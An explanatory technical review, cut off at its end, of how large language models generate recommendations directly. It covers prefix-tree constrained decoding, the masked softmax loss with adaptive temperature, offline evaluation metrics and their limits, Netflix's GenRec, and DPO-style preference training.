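# Controllability and alignment of large language models that generate recommendations directly

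## How a language model produces recommendations

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large stock of products, films, songs or articles, the few that a particular user is likely to want. The fixed set of items that a service can offer is its catalogue. In a conventional recommender, a model scores how well each item suits the user, and the service shows the items with the highest scores. In a generative recommender, a language model instead writes out the recommended items piece by piece, often with a sentence on why the user might like them. *Large Language Models for Generative Recommendation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the approach as recommending items without computing a ranking score for each candidate in turn.

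Li and colleagues also explain why a service might leave out the scoring step. A service with millions of items doesn't have the computing capacity to run its best model on all of them, so faster filters first narrow them to a few hundred and the best model ranks only those. A language model could in principle replace this whole pipeline, because even ten-symbol names drawn from a set of 1,000 symbols can identify 10^30 different items. However, the service loses some control over what is recommended. A scoring model may choose badly, but it can only choose from the catalogue, whereas a language model can write any text, including the title of a product that does not exist.

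In *A Survey on Generative Recommendation*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) use "generative recommendation" more broadly, for any recommender with a generative model somewhere in its pipeline, and they sort methods by where that model is used. At the data level, it writes synthetic user profiles or interactions to train another recommender. At the model level, it is the recommender. At the task level, it produces what a ranked list cannot contain, such as explanations and conversations. They divide the model level into language models trained on general text and adapted for recommendation, "large recommendation models" that companies design for their own records of user behaviour, and diffusion models, which turn random noise into a recommendation by repeated refinement. In their reading of the evidence, generation helps most where data on users are sparse, where the task calls for text, and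 where training is on a very large scale. They do not think it always beats scoring.

### Scoring a catalogue

The scoring model that matters most for what follows is SASRec, which Kang and McAuley (2018) introduced in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*. Its input is a user's history, meaning the items the user bought, watched or reviewed, in order. SASRec represents every item as a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. A mechanism called self-attention gives each past item a weight, so that the prediction can rest on the latest purchase for one user and on older ones for another, and the model condenses the weighted history into a single vector *h*. The score of item *i* is then the dot product of *h* with that item's own vector:

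$$r_i = h \cdot m_i$$

SASRec outputs one score per catalogue item. During training, Kang and McAuley raised the score of the item that came next and lowered the score of a random item the user had never interacted with. An item without a vector has no score, so SASRec cannot recommend anything outside the service's catalogue.

Researchers still use SASRec, an older scoring model, as a baseline that new methods have to beat, but it can also supply training data for language models. In *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write lists of up to ten items. Because a user's record supplies only one item that truly came next, they put that item first and filled the remaining places with SASRec's suggestions. A language model trained this way learns in part to reproduce SASRec's rankings.

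### From a prompt to a title

A generative recommender first turns the user's history into a prompt, which is text for the model to continue. In an example from *MSL* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025), based on Amazon toy reviews, the prompt contains a list of toys the user has played with, including "LeapFrog Discovery Ball" and "Blokus Game", and a request for a new toy the user would like. The desired continuation is the title "MindWare Q-Ba-Maze Cool Colors".

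The model does not produce that title in one go. It predicts one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Llama 3, the open language model that Wang and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and at each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every one of them. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If $f(z)$ is the logit of token *z* and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the vocabulary, then

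$$P(z) = \frac{\exp(f(z))}{\sum_{z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \exp(f(z'))}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one. After choosing a token, the system appends it to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position.

Suppose a shop sells three games: *Copper Tide*, *Copper Lantern* and *Moss Parade*. For simplicity, each word is one token. The model has already written "Copper", and only three tokens have a noticeable probability of coming next. Their logits are 3 for "Kingdom", 2 for "Tide" and 1 for "Lantern". The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 30.2, so softmax gives 67% to "Kingdom", 24% to "Tide" and 9% to "Lantern". The most likely result is *Copper Kingdom*, a plausible title that the shop does not sell.

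The model calculates the probability of each token without consulting the shop's catalogue. Training on the shop's data can make the tokens in real titles more probable, but every other token in the vocabulary keeps some probability.

### The prefix tree and beam search

One remedy is to check each token against the catalogue before the system can choose it. The usual tool is a prefix tree (also called a trie), which stores every catalogue item as a path of tokens. For the three games it looks like this:

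```
start
├── Copper
│   ├── Tide ───── end
│   └── Lantern ── end
└── Moss
    └── Parade ─── end
```

In constrained decoding, the system can choose only valid tokens. A token is valid if the text so far, with that token added, still matches the beginning of some catalogue item's name. At the start, the valid tokens are "Copper" and "Moss". After "Copper" they are "Tide" and "Lantern", and after "Copper Tide" the only valid token is the marker that ends the title. Constrained decoding therefore excludes "Kingdom" after "Copper", and softmax over the two remaining tokens gives "Tide" 73% and "Lantern" 27%.

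In real catalogues, the restriction rules out almost all tokens. Wang and colleagues counted the valid tokens at each position in their training titles. Out of a vocabulary of 128,000, an average of about 54 tokens were valid for a set of 11,758 toys, and about 9 for a set of 2,414 office products. Building the tree took less than a second for each of their four datasets.

A recommender normally has to return several items, and the common method is beam search. At every step it keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial outputs, called beams, and extends each one. A title's score is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose the model gives "Copper" 60% and "Moss" 40% at the first step. A search with two beams keeps both words. At the second step, *Copper Tide* scores 0.60 × 0.73, or about 0.44, and *Copper Lantern* scores 0.60 × 0.27, or about 0.16. *Moss Parade* stays at 0.40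 because "Parade" is the only valid word after "Moss". The search returns *Copper Tide* and then *Moss Parade*. Wang and colleagues used ten beams to produce lists of ten.

### Three ways of naming an item

This example identifies games by their titles. Titles suit a language model because many of them appear in the ordinary text it was trained on, and users can read them. Li and colleagues describe the drawbacks: long names are slow to generate, two unrelated items can share a name, and closely related items can have names with nothing in common.

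A semantic ID avoids some of this by replacing the title with a short code of learned tokens that is similar for similar items. Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023) brought the idea to generative recommendation in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*. In their example, an item coded (10, 21, 35) should resemble one coded (10, 21, 40) more than one coded (10, 23, 32). These codes are hierarchical, which means each token refines the one before it. *Where Reasoning Matters* (2026) distinguishes them from parallel codes, which come from a different way of compressing the item's description. A model can still generate a code that matches no item in the catalogue. Liao and colleagues used codes with four positions and 256 possible tokens for each, which allows about 4.3 billion codes, nearly all of them belonging to no item. Rajput and colleagues found that their trained model seldom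 generated such a code, but nothing in the model prevented it.

The remaining option is to look the item up instead of having the model spell it out. When the model reaches the point where a recommendation belongs, the system takes the model's internal vector at that position, finds the nearest item vector in an index of the catalogue, and inserts that item's title into the text.

Liao and colleagues built all three versions on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In each version, the model first emits a start-of-item token, which marks where ordinary text stops and an item must follow. The constraint therefore applies only to the item, not to the surrounding sentences.

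### The hidden-last-item test

Researchers mostly evaluate recommendations against records of what people did in the past. In a typical procedure, Kang and McAuley hid each user's most recent item for the final test, used the second most recent to tune the model's settings, and trained the model on everything earlier. A prediction counts as correct if it contains the hidden item. The test is inexpensive and repeatable, but every other item counts as wrong, including ones the user would have liked.

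Two numbers summarise the results. The hit ratio, HR@k, is the share of test cases in which the hidden item appears among the top *k* recommendations. NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also takes account of position. With a single hidden item per case it reduces to a simple rule: if the item stands at rank *r*, with *r* no greater than *k*, the case earns

$$\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

and otherwise it earns zero. The final figure is the average over all cases.

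Suppose four test users each receive a list of ten recommendations. The hidden item ranks first for one user, third for the second and eighth for the third, and it is missing from the fourth user's list. Three of the four lists contain the hidden item, so HR@10 is 0.75. The NDCG credits are 1, 0.5, about 0.32 and 0, which average about 0.45. With lists of only five, the item in eighth place no longer counts, so HR falls to 0.50 and NDCG to 0.375.

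Published scores are far lower than this, and they depend heavily on the set-up. In Liao and colleagues' test on data from Steam, an online game store, SASRec reached an HR@10 of 0.069. The best language model, which generated titles under a prefix tree, reached 0.087, meaning it missed the hidden game more than nine times in ten. Kang and McAuley reported 0.873 for SASRec on Steam in 2018, but to save computation they ranked the hidden game against only 100 randomly drawn others. Ten random guesses would succeed about 10% of the time in that test, compared with less than 0.1% among all 13,047 games in their data. The two Steam datasets differ, but the number of competing games probably explains most of the gap.

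Smaller choices, such as how the data are prepared, also affect reported accuracy. On Amazon toys, SASRec's HR@10 is 0.059 in Liao and colleagues' study and 0.027 in Wang and colleagues'. Liao and colleagues kept only users with at least 17 interactions, while Wang and colleagues required only five and cut long histories into overlapping stretches. Scores are meaningfully comparable only within one study, and even there the language model does not always score higher. On Liao and colleagues' film data, SASRec scored 0.151 and the title-generating model 0.147, though the version with semantic IDs scored 0.170.

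### Four demands on a recommendation

When a user asks a generative recommender for "a relaxing game under 20 dollars" and it returns a title with a reason, the recommendation can fail in four ways: the game may not be in the catalogue, the user may not want it, it may cost more than 20 dollars, or the reason may be false. Avoiding one of these failures does little to prevent the others.

In Liao and colleagues' results on Amazon toys, three fine-tuned language models from earlier work had similar hit ratios but very different shares of recommended items outside the catalogue. CtrlRec had a hit ratio of 0.047 with 7.8% of its items outside the catalogue, PALR had 0.044 with 37%, and BIGRec had 0.041 with none. BIGRec never recommends an invented toy because it matches whatever the model writes to the closest real item, but it still had the lowest hit ratio of the three. The hit ratio (HR@k)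 does not separate invented toys from real toys that the user did not choose, because both count as misses. Without any fine-tuning, about 90% of the toys recommended by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were outside the catalogue.

The hidden-last-item test does not measure whether a model follows a request, because its records contain purchases and reviews but no requests. *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says they hate horror films and is recommended one later in the same conversation. The film is real, and other viewers with a similar history may well have watched it. The paper's argument is based on the literature rather than an experiment, but the gap it describes is easy to confirm from the definitions of the metrics.

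Li and colleagues pointed out in their 2023 survey that a model may recommend something that does not fit the price range, colour or brand a user puts in the prompt. Until then, research on control had dealt mainly with the explanations for recommendations and very little with the items recommended. Li and colleagues said more research on controlling the items was urgently needed.

In that earlier work, controlling an explanation meant controlling its subject. For example, a user who cares about a restaurant's price should get an explanation about price. This control does not ensure that the explanation is true. In one of the survey's examples, the prompt asks for an explanation that mentions a film's acting, and the model answers that the acting is attractive. It could give the same answer about a film with bad acting. The standard automatic scores, BLEU and ROUGE, do little to detect such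 errors because they measure how many words the generated text shares with a reference text, usually taken from a user's review. For example, "the battery lasts two hours" shares four of its five words with "the battery lasts two days", though the two claims describe very different batteries.

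## Why the training loss favours plausible titles over wanted items

A general language model's training data includes many product titles, but not the purchase records of a particular shop. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on examples from that shop. Each example pairs a prompt describing a user's history with the title of the item the user chose next. Researchers treat that item as the one the user wanted.

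Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the examples. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the loss from general language training. For a wanted title with the tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, and with $f$ and $\mathcal{Z}$ again standing for the logits and the vocabulary, this loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log \frac{\exp(f(y_t))}{\sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \exp(f(z))}$$

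The fraction is the softmax probability of the correct token, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.02 adds 3.91.

The softmax denominator covers the whole vocabulary, so the loss compares the wanted title with every other string the model could write. Suppose a shop sells *Copper Tide*, *Copper Lantern* and *Moss Parade*, and a customer bought *Copper Tide*. After "Copper", the model can raise the probability of "Tide" by lowering that of "Lantern", which is part of another product's title, or that of "Kingdom", which is in none of the titles. Both changes reduce the loss, but only lowering "Lantern" improves the choice between products.

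### Splitting the loss in two

Wang and colleagues separated these two routes to a lower loss. The probability of the correct token is the share of probability that goes to valid tokens, multiplied by the correct token's share among the valid ones. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the loss at each position splits into two terms:

$$-\log P(y_t) = \underbrace{-\log \frac{\sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}_{valid}} \exp(f(z))}{\sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \exp(f(z))}}_{\text{validity term}} \; \underbrace{-\log \frac{\exp(f(y_t))}{\sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}_{valid}} \exp(f(z))}}_{\text{choice term}}$$

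The validity term is small when the model puts nearly all its probability on tokens that can lead to any real title. The choice term is small when most of the probability on those tokens goes to the wanted one.

Suppose that at one position the exponentiated logit is 2 for the wanted token, and the exponentiated logits sum to 8 for the other valid tokens and 90 for the invalid ones. The table compares this model with two improved versions of it.

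| Model | Wanted | Other valid | Invalid | Validity term | Choice term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2 | 8 | 90 | 2.30 | 1.61 | 3.91 |
| Fewer invalid tokens | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| Perfect choice of item | 10 | 0 | 90 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

Cutting the invalid sum from 90 to 10 lowers the loss from 3.91 to 2.30, but the wanted token still has only 20% of the probability among real items. A model that gave 90% of its probability to invalid tokens and the other 10% to the wanted token would have the same loss. With constrained decoding, which blocks invalid tokens, this second model would always be right at this position, while the first would usually be wrong.

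The formula also gives the size of the push that each training step applies to a token's logit. An unwanted token is pushed down by an amount equal to its probability. In the starting model, this means a total push of 0.90 on the invalid tokens and only 0.08 on the valid but unwanted ones. The choice term alone would push the valid but unwanted tokens down by 0.80, but the validity term pushes all valid tokens up in proportion to their current probability, which cancels nine-tenths of that effect. The wanted token still gets a strong upward push, so the model does learn something about the customer's choice, but almost all the downward pressure falls on strings that the shop could never recommend.

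Wang and colleagues checked whether this imbalance occurs in practice. While training on Amazon toy and book data, they measured how much each term contributed to the gradient, which determines how the model's parameters are updated. The validity term contributed far more than the choice term. They then trained one model on the whole loss and another on the choice term alone. The choice term fell quickly in the model trained on it alone, but much more slowly in the one trained on the whole loss.

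The comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove that the recommendations improve. Almost any quantity falls faster when training minimises it alone, and a model can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising them. The more important evidence comes from items the model has not seen users choose.

### Invented titles that the user might like

The validity term also makes the doubtful assumption that users would not want items with invented titles. It lowers the probability of every such title, just as the choice term lowers the probability of real items the user passed over. Wang and colleagues give the example of a Marvel fan who has watched "Iron Man 1". The fan would probably enjoy a film called "Iron Man: AI Rebellion" if it existed, and "Iron Man 4" may be missing from the catalogue only because no studio has released it. Ordinary fine-tuning treats both as negative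 examples, meaning items the model should learn not to recommend.

Training a model not to recommend a film that doesn't exist loses the service no sales directly, but it may do indirect harm. The same parameters produce the probabilities of real and invented titles, so lowering the probability of "Iron Man: AI Rebellion" for this fan could also weaken what the model has learned about the fan's taste for similar films. Wang and colleagues support this argument with an example, but none of their experiments separates this effect from the imbalance between the two terms.

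The same objection applies to real items. A person who bought one board game might have been just as happy with another, but the choice term still lowers the other game's probability. Removing the validity term would therefore stop the penalty on invented titles without fixing this problem.

*Token-level Collaborative Alignment for LLM-based Generative Recommendation* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by letting more than one token count as a right answer. A conventional recommender such as SASRec scores all the items that still match the text so far, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of items that share the same next token gives a distribution over tokens. The training label for each token is then a mixture of this distribution and the usual label, 1 for the wanted token and 0 for the rest.

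For example, suppose that after "Copper" SASRec gives *Copper Tide* 70% and *Copper Lantern* 30%, and that its opinion has a weight of 0.2 in the mixture. The label for "Tide" becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.94, and the label for "Lantern" becomes 0.06. Lin and colleagues take the logarithm of the label-weighted sum of the model's probabilities:

$$-\log\big(0.94\,P(\text{Tide}) + 0.06\,P(\text{Lantern})\big)$$

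"Lantern" now gets a little credit, and an invented continuation such as "Kingdom" gets none. The loss is still lowest when the model gives all its probability to "Tide", so the change softens the penalty for a reasonable alternative without training the model to reproduce SASRec's percentages. Lin and colleagues reported better recommendations across the language models and conventional recommenders they combined. But the method depends on the conventional recommender's predictions, including the wrong ones.

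### The masked softmax loss

Wang and colleagues' own remedy is to drop the validity term and train on the choice term alone. They call the result the masked softmax loss, because it masks the invalid tokens out of the softmax:

$$\mathcal{L}_{masked} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log \frac{\exp(f(y_t))}{\sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}_{valid}} \exp(f(z))}$$

The only change from the ordinary loss is which tokens are summed in the denominator. A prefix tree supplies these tokens. Because the sum has far fewer terms, training ran faster than with the ordinary loss, by 4.4% on toys and 6.7% on books.

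The masked loss does not penalise a model for inventing titles. If the model can choose freely from the vocabulary, it may well invent more of them than before, so the masked loss makes sense only with constrained decoding. The loss then focuses on the choice between real items, and the prefix tree ensures that the model writes only valid titles.

Wang and colleagues also proved a connection between the masked loss and the ranking score NDCG. Multiplying the masked probabilities of a title's tokens gives the item a probability *p*, and these probabilities sum to 1 over the catalogue. If the wanted item stands at rank *r*, then *r* items, including the wanted one, have a probability of at least *p*. Their total cannot exceed 1, so *p* is at most 1/*r* and the masked loss, −log *p*, is at least log *r*. The NDCG credit at rank *r* is never below 1/*r*, and therefore

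$$-\log \text{NDCG} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{masked} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}$$

The right-hand inequality holds because the ordinary loss has additional terms in its denominators.

The masked loss gives a firmer guarantee about the wanted item's rank than the ordinary loss does. If the item's title is a single token in the starting model above, its masked probability of 0.20 guarantees a rank of fifth or better, and so an NDCG credit of at least 0.39. Its ordinary probability of 0.02 guarantees only a rank of fiftieth or better and a credit of at least 0.18.

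This guarantee covers the worst case, so a tighter bound may not produce a better ranking. It also applies to the training examples rather than to new users, and it assumes that the system ranks items by their full probabilities, which beam search with a few beams only approximates. The proof is a good reason to try the masked loss, but measuring any benefit requires experiments.

### Positions with only one valid token

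At some positions, only one token is valid. In the three-game shop, "Moss" can only be followed by "Parade", so the masked probability of "Parade" is 1 whatever the model predicts, and the masked loss is zero. Later papers have handled such positions in opposite ways.

The recommender in *Jev-GR* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) predicts semantic IDs and considers only the valid symbols at each position. Where only one symbol is valid, the loss is zero. The researchers regard this as correct, because every customer who reaches that position must take the same step, which reveals nothing about preference. They divide an item's total loss by the number of positions that offer a real choice, so that an item doesn't get more weight just because its code has more of them. If a four-symbol code has two such positions, they divide by two. Dividing by the full length of the code instead lowered both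 recall and NDCG on two Amazon datasets, one of industrial supplies and one of tools.

*Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu, 2026) makes the other choice for a film recommender that writes titles. It masks invalid tokens where at least two tokens are valid, but uses the full vocabulary where only one is, because a position with a single candidate would otherwise contribute nothing to training. Training therefore still teaches the model to complete a title after the first tokens have identified the film. Constrained decoding would fill in the remaining tokens correctly anyway, so by Wang and colleagues' argument the model doesn't need this training to choose the film.

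### Weak gradients and the adaptive temperature

Masking can also weaken the training signal where several tokens are valid. The push on the wanted token equals one minus its probability. Suppose training has changed the example to 9 for the wanted token, 1 for the other valid tokens and 90 for the invalid ones. The wanted token then has a probability of 9% under the ordinary loss, which gives a push of 0.91, but 90% under the masked loss, which gives a push of 0.10. As the masked probability approaches 1, the push approaches zero, a problem known as a vanishing gradient.

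Wang and colleagues found that masking substantially reduced these pushes, in some cases almost to zero. On Amazon office products, 61% of the pushes below 0.1 occurred in the first three tokens of a title. Those tokens matter most to the recommendation because they narrow the catalogue to a few possible items.

Wang and colleagues correct this by dividing every logit by a temperature τ before the softmax. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With τ = 2, the ratio between the wanted token and its valid rivals falls from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, the wanted token's probability drops from 90% to 75%, and the push rises from 0.10 to 0.25. They also multiply the loss by τ so that dividing the logits doesn't shrink the gradient again.

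The best temperature was 1.5 for books and 4.5 for toys, and using one dataset's value on another could cost a lot of accuracy. Trying out many temperatures is expensive with a large language model, so Wang and colleagues derived a way to set it during training. It aims to keep the wanted token's masked probability near a target η, which they fixed at 0.25. They assume that the logits of valid tokens follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², which was close to what they observed. If *m* is the average number of valid tokens and *f* the logit of the wanted one, the condition is approximately

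$$\frac{\exp(f/\tau)}{m \, \exp\!\left(\mu/\tau + \sigma^2/2\tau^2\right)} = \eta$$

The denominator is the number of valid tokens multiplied by their average exponentiated score. Solving the equation for τ gives the adaptive temperature, which changes with the logits during training. Each token could have its own temperature, but Wang and colleagues use one value for all training examples to keep training stable.

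### Results on four Amazon datasets

Wang and colleagues tested the masked loss on Amazon data for toys, books, clothing and office products, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They applied it to three existing recommenders: BIGRec, which describes the user's history in words, and LLaRA and A-LLM, which also feed the model item vectors from a conventional recommender. The masked loss performed best in all 12 combinations of dataset and recommender. Its NDCG@10 was on average 42.24% higher than that of the better alternative in each case, which was either the ordinary loss or S-DPO, a method that trains on preferences between items. The average gain over the ordinary loss alone was about 60%.

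The absolute numbers are small. With the masked loss, the share of BIGRec's lists containing the hidden item rose from 3.5% to 4.9% on toys and from 5.3% to 6.7% on office products. NDCG@10 on office products doubled from 0.022 to 0.044, so the masked loss mainly moved correct items higher up the list there and found relatively few additional ones.

Wang and colleagues ran BIGRec with different combinations of mask and temperature to see which part of the method was responsible. The table gives the NDCG@10 for each combination.

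| Training loss | Toys | Books | Clothing | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0182 | 0.0137 | 0.0073 | 0.0220 |
| Ordinary, best temperature found by search | 0.0182 | 0.0146 | 0.0074 | 0.0248 |
| Masked, no temperature | 0.0171 | 0.0151 | 0.0097 | 0.0135 |
| Masked, best temperature found by search | 0.0280 | 0.0182 | 0.0130 | 0.0418 |
| Masked, adaptive temperature | 0.0288 | 0.0172 | 0.0120 | 0.0438 |

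Masking without a temperature did worse than the ordinary loss on toys and office products, where NDCG@10 fell by 6% and 39% respectively. This suggests that the validity term, which the mask removes, was not the only obstacle. A temperature without the mask also did little, so the large gains came from combining the two. Raising the learning rate was not an adequate substitute because it enlarges all updates by the same factor, whereas a temperature mainly strengthens those that had become too weak.

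Consistent with this, Liao and colleagues found that a similar mask without a temperature raised NDCG@10 by only 1% to 4% once decoding was constrained.

*BEAR* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, compared the losses again on the same four datasets. It used constrained beam search for all the language models, so differences in how the systems excluded invented titles cannot explain the results. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in BIGRec, the masked loss raised NDCG@10 substantially on toys (from 0.0157 to 0.0301), clothing (from 0.0071 to 0.0115) and office products (from 0.0226 to 0.0388). On books the gain was small (from 0.0101 to 0.0117), and it disappeared with the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.0137 with the ordinary loss and 0.0135 with the masked one. Confirmation from an unrelated group and on data from outside Amazon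 would make the case much stronger.

Even if a new loss improves on the ordinary one, the language model may still not be worth using. In Wang and colleagues' tests, BIGRec trained with the ordinary loss did worse than the scoring model BERT4Rec on all four datasets. With the masked loss, BIGRec was well ahead on three, but the two practically tied on books, at 0.0172 for BIGRec and 0.0171 for BERT4Rec.

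The loss also affects scoring models. SASRec was originally trained to rank the next item above one random alternative, which is easier than ranking it above the whole catalogue. When a language model beats such a baseline, part of its lead may come from its harder training task. *Understanding the Role of Cross-Entropy Loss* (2024) examined how this kind of softmax loss affects such comparisons and concluded that existing recommenders based on language models were less effective than claimed.

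### Separate terms for ranking and language at Netflix

The masked loss still scores titles token by token. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes Netflix's attempt at a more thorough separation. The system has a language model at its core, but it recommends by ranking the catalogue directly, without writing titles.

The model reads a text description of the member's viewing history and current situation, such as the device and time of day, and condenses it into one vector. An added ranking head scores every catalogue item against that vector, much as SASRec does, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The softmax includes no invalid tokens, so the ranking loss has no validity term and the head cannot recommend anything outside the catalogue.

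Netflix trains the model in two phases. Phase 1 adapts an open-source language model to Netflix's catalogue and its members' behaviour. Phase 2, which Netflix repeats more often to keep up with new titles and changing tastes, minimises a weighted sum of losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \mathcal{L}_{ranking} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{language} + \gamma \mathcal{L}_{miscellaneous}$$

The weights add up to 1, and the engineers tune them on past data. The ranking term raises the scores of items that members later watched for a long time or rated highly, and it gives more weight to behaviour that Netflix associates with long-term satisfaction. The language term is the ordinary next-token loss on the text of histories, descriptions and titles.

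Li, Houthooft and colleagues give several reasons for keeping the language term. It adds textual information that may help the ranking, preserves the model's ability to understand language and respond to instructions in the prompt, and leaves open the option of writing explanations later. With a single ordinary loss, the model has to learn both how titles read and which title a member wants. GenRec uses a separate term for each task, and the engineers set the weights.

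On past data, GenRec improved mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the rank of the correct item) by about 1.6% over Netflix's existing ranking model, which had been tuned for years. GenRec needed about 40 times fewer labelled examples in Phase 2, though that figure leaves out the data used in Phase 1. In a four-week A/B test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, GenRec raised the company's main metric by 0.006% relative to the existing model, a very small but statistically significant improvement.

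In other tests, starting from the Phase 1 model instead of an off-the-shelf one improved offline ranking by 10% to 20%. Phase 2 added another 35% to 50% when the Phase 1 model was fresh, and about 80% two weeks later, when that model was out of date.

These results show that a language model with its own ranking loss can compete with a mature production system. It is unclear how much separating the two losses contributed, because GenRec also differs from the old model in its architecture, inputs and earlier training. Li, Houthooft and colleagues report no version without the language term, so the term's effect on ranking, prompt following and text quality is unmeasured.

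### The next item as a stand-in for what the user wants

All the offline results above assume that the item a person chose next is the item that person wanted. But people can only choose from what they have noticed, and they also buy gifts and settle for what is in stock. The masked loss has the same weakness as the hidden-last-item test, which gives no credit for suitable items missing from the records, as *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) points out. The loss's bound on NDCG concerns the rank of the recorded choice, so even perfect training would reproduce what people did in their circumstances.

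*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) examined how much this matters when researchers compare models. The study ranked 97 configurations of conventional recommenders by how well each predicted hidden film ratings, then ranked them again against 51 MovieLens users' stated interest in watching a large selection of films.

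Kendall's tau measures the agreement between the two rankings, and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For lists of ten films that users were very interested in watching, the highest value under any version of the hidden-ratings test was 0.29. At that level, the two rankings agree about which of two models is better in roughly 65% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. For lists of 100 films, the highest value was 0.43.

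The study shows that a higher score on hidden items is weak evidence that a list interests people more. Two versions of one model, BiasedSVD, were among the best by the users' own judgements, but their best ranks in the hidden-ratings tests were 22nd and 23rd. The study didn't include language models or compare training losses, so it cannot show whether the masked loss would still perform best if users judged the lists.

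## Training on preferences and ranking rewards

Ordinary fine-tuning and the masked softmax loss both train a model on one correct title at a time. Developers can also train it on comparisons, such as "this user preferred *Copper Tide* to *Moss Parade*". This is closer to a recommender's task of ranking items. Training on comparisons usually comes after ordinary fine-tuning has taught the model what the titles look like.

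### Direct preference optimisation

The technique comes from chatbots. People choose between pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. In a recommender, the chosen answer $e_p$ is the title of the item the user took next, and the rejected answer $e_d$ is the title of some other item. For a prompt *x*, the loss is

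$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(e_p|x)}{\pi_{ref}(e_p|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(e_d|x)}{\pi_{ref}(e_d|x)}\right)$$

Here π gives the probabilities of the model in training. The reference model, $\pi_{ref}$, is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model that this stage starts from. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen title and halves the probability of the rejected title, the loss falls to 0.22.

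Each of the two terms inside σ is a title's implicit reward, which replaces the reward model's score. It measures how far the title's probability has moved from its value under the reference model, and β controls how freely the model can depart from that reference. In *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried β values from 0.1 to 5 on music data. A low β reduced both the hit ratio and the share of valid answers, probably because the model lost some of what it had learned in fine-tuning. A very high β kept the model too close to the reference model to learn the ranking.

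A user passes over thousands of items for each one chosen, so a single rejected title uses little of the available information. Chen and colleagues therefore extended DPO to S-DPO, which compares one chosen title with several rejected ones. Writing *r(e)* for the implicit reward of a title and $\mathcal{E}_d$ for the set of rejected titles, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{S\text{-}DPO} = -\log \frac{\exp(r(e_p))}{\exp(r(e_p)) + \sum_{e_d \in \mathcal{E}_d} \exp(r(e_d))}$$

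This is a softmax over whole titles, and with one rejected title it reduces to DPO. It pushes down hardest on the rejected titles with the highest implicit rewards. For example, if β is 1 and there are two rejected titles, one with a probability 50% above its reference value and one 50% below, the first gets three-quarters of the downward push.

### What S-DPO achieved

Chen and colleagues tested S-DPO in 2024 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on films, books and music. Each prompt listed the correct item among about 20 random ones, and the model had to name it. It succeeded 53% of the time on films and 66% on books and music. These hit ratios were 11% to 47% higher than those of the next-best method, LLaRA.

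The comparison with LLaRA overstates the effect of the preference stage. In a further test on the music data with the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, ordinary fine-tuning alone scored 0.598, far above LLaRA's 0.451, and S-DPO with eight rejected titles raised the score to 0.637. With Mistral 7B, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.783 on music and S-DPO scored 0.782. S-DPO raised Mistral's score on films from 0.421 to 0.495, but that test had only about 95 users, so the gain amounts to seven people.

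Wang and colleagues ran S-DPO on the harder task of finding the item in the whole catalogue, and reported that it was unstable because its results depend on which rejected titles the sampler draws. Across random seeds, NDCG@10 varied by 16.4% on Amazon toys and 15.3% on books, compared with 2.0% and 2.9% for their masked loss. Training also took about four times as long. Some results were worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. With the A-LLM recommender on books, NDCG@10 dropped from 0.0132 to 0.0093.

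S-DPO still had a higher NDCG@10 than ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and both exceptions were on books. Its longer training happens only once and does not slow down recommendations afterwards. S-DPO also only needs a fine-tuned model as its reference, so a developer could start from one trained with the masked loss, though Wang and colleagues do not report this combination.

The defence is only partly convincing. Several of the ten gains, such as A-LLM's rise from 0.0197 to 0.0201 on toys, are smaller than the variation between seeds. S-DPO also trailed the masked loss in all 12 comparisons. Still, the results suggest that training on preferences usually gives some improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

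### Why easy negatives teach little

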